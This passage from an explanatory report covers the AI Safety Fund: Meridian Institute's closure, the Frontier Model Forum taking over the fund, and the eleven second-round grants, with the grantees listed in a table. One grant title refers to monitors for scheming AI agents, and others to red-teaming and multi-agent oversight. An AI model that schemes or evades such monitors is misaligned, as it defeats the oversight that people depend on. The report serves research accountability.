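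A reasonable case for involving the companies anyway is that they know their models' weaknesses better than most outsiders and have to act on the results. When Meridian was about to close, the AI Safety Fund's homepage presented the FMF's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage for the fund's next manager. That connection could also lead a funder to avoid questions that would embarrass them.

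Company money is not unusual in this field. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a £15 million research fund whose supporters include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. British and Canadian government bodies also back that fund, but they did not back the AI Safety Fund.

Meridian, which was separate from the AI companies, announced its closure in June 2025, about five months after the last deadline, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took over the fund. According to its annual report, the FMF itself awarded the second round in November 2025. All six members of the FMF's board hold senior posts at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. The FMF described the selection as a rigorous review but did not say whether Meridian's evaluators had already chosen the winners or whether the board took part in the decision.

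## The grants awarded and the transfer of the fund

The Meridian Institute (2025) announced on May 12, 2025, that it was shutting down, just over three months after the last call closed. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) dates the announcement to June instead. The winners of the three calls did not become public until December.

### Why Meridian closed

Meridian had worked since 1997 as a nonprofit consultancy on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health. In its notice, it attributed its financial crisis to a decline in new projects and the poor funding environment for American nonprofits. Its board chair, Kevin Cavanaugh, said that recent policy changes had hurt an organization whose finances were already weak.

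These troubles seem largely unrelated to the AI Safety Fund. The fund's money came from AI companies and private philanthropy, and Meridian did not mention the fund in the notice. Meridian planned to lay off most of its staff, put its general counsel in charge and finish winding down by the end of September. It was still exploring whether other organizations could take over some of its initiatives, so applicants had no public assurance in May that anyone would complete the round.

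### The Forum takes over

By June 13, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) was taking questions about the fund at an email address on its own domain, which it listed in a post that day about its support for biology research. It has not published the terms or exact date of the transfer.

The transfer left the fund without an outside administrator. According to its current page, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) now manages the fund directly, though it describes the research the fund supports in almost the same way as before. Two more AI companies, Amazon and Meta, are also connected to the fund through the FMF. They joined the FMF in May 2024, according to its news list, but neither is among the fund's listed supporters.

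The fund was large relative to its new manager, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's annual report lists $3 million in operating revenue for the 2025 fiscal year, well below the value of the second round of grants.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) also pays for research outside the fund, including the laboratory uplift study with Sentinel Bio. It promised that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review that study's results and decide when to release them. Such a board can keep dangerous details out of print, and it prevents the companies behind the FMF from deciding alone what the public sees. The FMF has not announced a similar arrangement for the fund's own grants.

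### The second round in figures

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) named the recipients on December 11, 2025. Eleven organizations had received more than $5 million in total. There were over 100 proposals, so the success rate was below 11%. The FMF did not break the proposals down by call, so readers can't tell whether a biosecurity team had better odds than a team working on agents.

The eleven grants averaged about $450,000, based on a total of $5 million. The annual report of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) gives a slightly more exact total of more than $5.2 million, or about $473,000 per grant. In the first round, twelve recipients shared $4 million, or about $333,000 each, so the new grants were around 40% larger on average. The new average was within the limits of all three calls. The FMF did not publish the individual amounts.

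If the unsuccessful teams asked for similar sums, the proposals totaled at least $47 million, about four times the size of the fund, so most would have been rejected however good they were. Meridian had offered to forward strong applications to other philanthropists, but there is no public record of whether any of the 90 or more rejected teams found money that way.

The announcement came almost eleven months after the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls closed, and more than ten months after the agent call closed. The annual report dates the awards to November 2025. The FMF has not published the dates of individual payments, so some grantees may have received their money earlier.

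A wait of this length is a particular problem for research on frontier models. Teams that applied in January 2025 had planned their work around the models of that time, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Researchers can run an existing benchmark on a newer model fairly easily, but an uplift study is harder to update because the team has to choose a model before the participants start and can't switch halfway through.

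### Who chose the grantees

No public source shows who made the final selection. The annual report credits the FMF with awarding the grants, which could mean that it judged the proposals or only approved and paid for an inherited list.

The timetable fits both readings. Meridian had more than three months between the last deadline and its closure notice, enough time for evaluators to score 100 proposals. But the FMF managed the fund for about five months before the awards, and it would hardly have needed that long just to sign agreements with winners already chosen. It may have repeated part of the review, or the transfer of money and contracts may have been slow.

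Who chose the winners matters because Meridian had promised applicants that critical views of the funders would not count against them. Meridian was responsible for keeping its own promise if its evaluators made the choice, but if the FMF did, the decision belonged to a body run by the companies that applicants might have criticized. The list of winners can't settle this because it doesn't show who was turned down or why.

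### The eleven projects

In its December announcement, the Frontier Model Forum listed the project titles but did not say which call each project belonged to. The last column of this table is an inference from the titles and the organizations' usual work.

| Project | Grantee | Likely call |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven Detection of Protein Mimetic Biothreats with BioSentinel | California Institute of Technology | Biosecurity |
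| Automated Red-Teaming for Biosecurity Risks | Faculty AI | Biosecurity |
| Pioneering AI-Driven Experimental Design | FutureHouse | Probably biosecurity |
| Evaluating AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Operations | Morgan State University | Cybersecurity |
| ICS Benchmark and Human Uplift Study | Nemesys Insights | Cybersecurity |
| Building black box scheming monitors for Frontier AI agents | Apollo Research | AI agents |
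| Scalable, Decentralized Oversight for Multi-Agent Networks | Institute for Decentralized AI | AI agents |
| Analyzing the Emergent Role of Sanctioning in Regulating Multi-Agent LLM Systems | University of Toronto | AI agents |
| Evaluations to Assess Agent AIs' Execution of Tasks That Could Enable Large-scale Harm | SecureBio | Biosecurity or AI agents |
| Cybersecurity Risk Evaluations of AI Agents with Computer Interaction Capabilities | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity or AI agents |
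| Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models | FAR.AI | Unclear |

Four of these are uncertain. SecureBio works on biological threats, but its project's title is about agents and doesn't specify the type of harm. The Illinois project could have been a response to either the cybersecurity call for realistic tests of attacks or the December call for evaluations of agents. FutureHouse builds AI systems for biological research, and its project's subtitle includes "Benchmarks for Responsible Innovation", so the biosecurity call is the most likely match. FAR.AI is a nonprofit that studies AI safety in general, and its project's title doesn't suggest a particular field.

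Three projects clearly belong to the agent call, which leaves at most eight for the two November calls. Meridian had planned eight to ten grants under those calls, so it met that minimum only if all four projects whose call is uncertain were November applications.

The clearest matches are in cybersecurity, where two projects fit Meridian's request for uplift studies. "ICS" in the Nemesys title most likely stands for industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places like power plants and factories. This is a new subject for the company, whose earlier benchmark was about bacteria. Morgan State's subtitle describes a comparison of human performance with and without AI tools. It is unclear from the title whether the study has another comparison group, such as people with an expert coach.

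In the agent call, the Institute for Decentralized AI, part of the Cosmos Institute, applied scalable oversight to networks of many agents. The Toronto project fits Meridian's interest in behavior that developers did not expect. "Sanctioning" presumably means that agents penalize one another for breaking a rule, as people do. Agents that develop this habit without instruction could make a network more orderly, or they could enforce a bad rule.

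The Caltech project fits the biosecurity topics less clearly. Its title suggests a tool for spotting proteins that imitate known threats, whereas most of the call was about measuring what AI models can do. It may have been a proposal outside the listed topics, which the calls allowed.

Judging by the titles, seven of the eleven projects mainly measure something, through benchmarks, red-teaming, risk evaluations or comparisons between people. The first round had the same emphasis. No title refers to unlearning or to safeguards for open-weight models, although these protection topics made up a third of the topics in the biosecurity call. FAR.AI's project compares safety with adversaries in some way and may concern safeguards, but its title is too general to tell.

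The project titles also don't mention two topics from the December call, cryptographic identity for agents and the authentication of synthetic media. The annual report of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) still lists synthetic content among the risks the second round addresses. One of the projects may cover it without naming it in the title, or the FMF may have repeated the topics of the calls without checking them against the winners, as its December announcement introduced the projects with a similar list. Without the number of applications on each topic, it is impossible to say whether these gaps came from the reviewers' choices or from a lack of good proposals.

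### Published results

A partial search in December 2026 found no paper from the second round that credits the AI Safety Fund. The search did not cover the projects at Caltech, Faculty AI or the Institute for Decentralized AI.

SecureBio has published two papers on subjects close to its grant. The closer match is *ABC-Bench*, by Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), which benchmarks AI agents on biological tasks. It acknowledges funding from Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "additional collaborator organizations". The AI Safety Fund could be one of those unnamed organizations, but so could many others. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, by Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), acknowledges financial support only from Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

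*LABBench2* (2026), the successor to a biology benchmark that FutureHouse researchers published in 2024, also has a subject similar to that of FutureHouse's grant. Its acknowledgments list the experts who wrote and checked the tasks but no funder. A similar subject isn't enough to attribute any of these three papers to the fund, because organizations that build benchmarks usually have several projects and funders at once.

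It is also early to expect results. A one-year project that started when the FMF made the awards would have finished only in November 2026, and writing and review take more time. Some of the biosecurity and cybersecurity findings may never appear in full, because the calls allowed grantees to restrict access to dangerous material. A short public summary would usually still be possible, but the FMF has not published one for any of the eleven projects.

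### The remaining money

The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the fund's remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks, but it has not said what those bottlenecks are, how much money is left or how it will find researchers.

The amount left in the fund is hard to work out because the Frontier Model Forum's figures are slightly inconsistent. Its fund page describes an initiative of more than $10 million, while its annual report gives the total as $12 million. The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, which would leave at most $2.8 million before administrative costs. But the report's opening letter gives the amount already allocated as more than $10 million, which would leave less than $2 million. The higher allocation figure could include administrative costs or grants outside the two rounds, or it could be loosely rounded. At the average grant size of the second round,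 the remainder would pay for about six more grants at best, and perhaps no more than four.

With so little money left, a narrow focus makes sense. Another open call could attract 100 proposals for a handful of grants and take most of a year. But the FMF defines the problem in advance, so a researcher with a question it hasn't thought of has less chance of support.

The fund may not hold another open call. While Meridian ran the fund, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) used its fund page to invite researchers interested in future rounds to fill in a form. The current page has no such invitation, and its reference to "remaining funds" suggests the FMF intends to spend what is left rather than raise more.

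There is no sign of a new grant or call since the December 2025 awards. In August 2026, the fund's page listed only two rounds. In September, the Frontier Model Forum's news page had no later item about the fund, although it included the Forum's testimony at a congressional hearing in June 2026.
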